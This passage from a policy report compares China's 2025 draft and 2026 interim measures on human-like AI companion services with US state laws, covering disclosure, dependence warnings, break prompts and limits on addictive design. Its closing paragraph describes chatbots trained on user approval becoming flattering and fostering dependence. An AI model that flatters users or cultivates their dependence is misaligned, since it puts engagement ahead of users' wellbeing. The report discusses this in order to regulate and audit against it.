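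China regulates dependence more directly, for adults as well as children. Its measures on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. As translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. This definition depends on what a service does, so it could include a general chatbot.

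The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), the draft preceding the measures, covered all five matters. Companies would have had to tell users that they were talking to an AI, warn them about dependence, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when someone threatened suicide. Most unusually, the draft barred companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce addiction.

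The final measures keep much of this approach. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they include safety assessments, steps against addiction, and protections for minors and elderly people. Article 10 sets a requirement for how companies design these services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. The measures also ban catering to users excessively, which comes close to prohibiting designs that put users' comfort ahead of their wellbeing.

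Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes the difference between the countries to their assumptions about users. Xin argues that the New York and California laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let adults decide what kind of relationship they want, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's draft treated users as vulnerable and required companies to build social values into the design. The contrast fits the laws Xin compared, but New York's new rules for minors are closer to the Chinese approach. China's approach also gives officials much more say over which relationships are good for people, the power that critics of paternalism fear.

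A rule about design goals is also hard to enforce. An inspector can see whether an app displays a notice, but would need access to the company's reward models and tests to find out what the company trains for. Even then, a company could make users dependent without intending to, by training its chatbot on their approval. Anderson and colleagues want any company that sells a wellbeing mode to publish what it optimises for, and to repeat the same tests after each major update to see whether the chatbot has become more flattering. If the company had also collected data on users' later wellbeing, an auditor could compare the test results with it.
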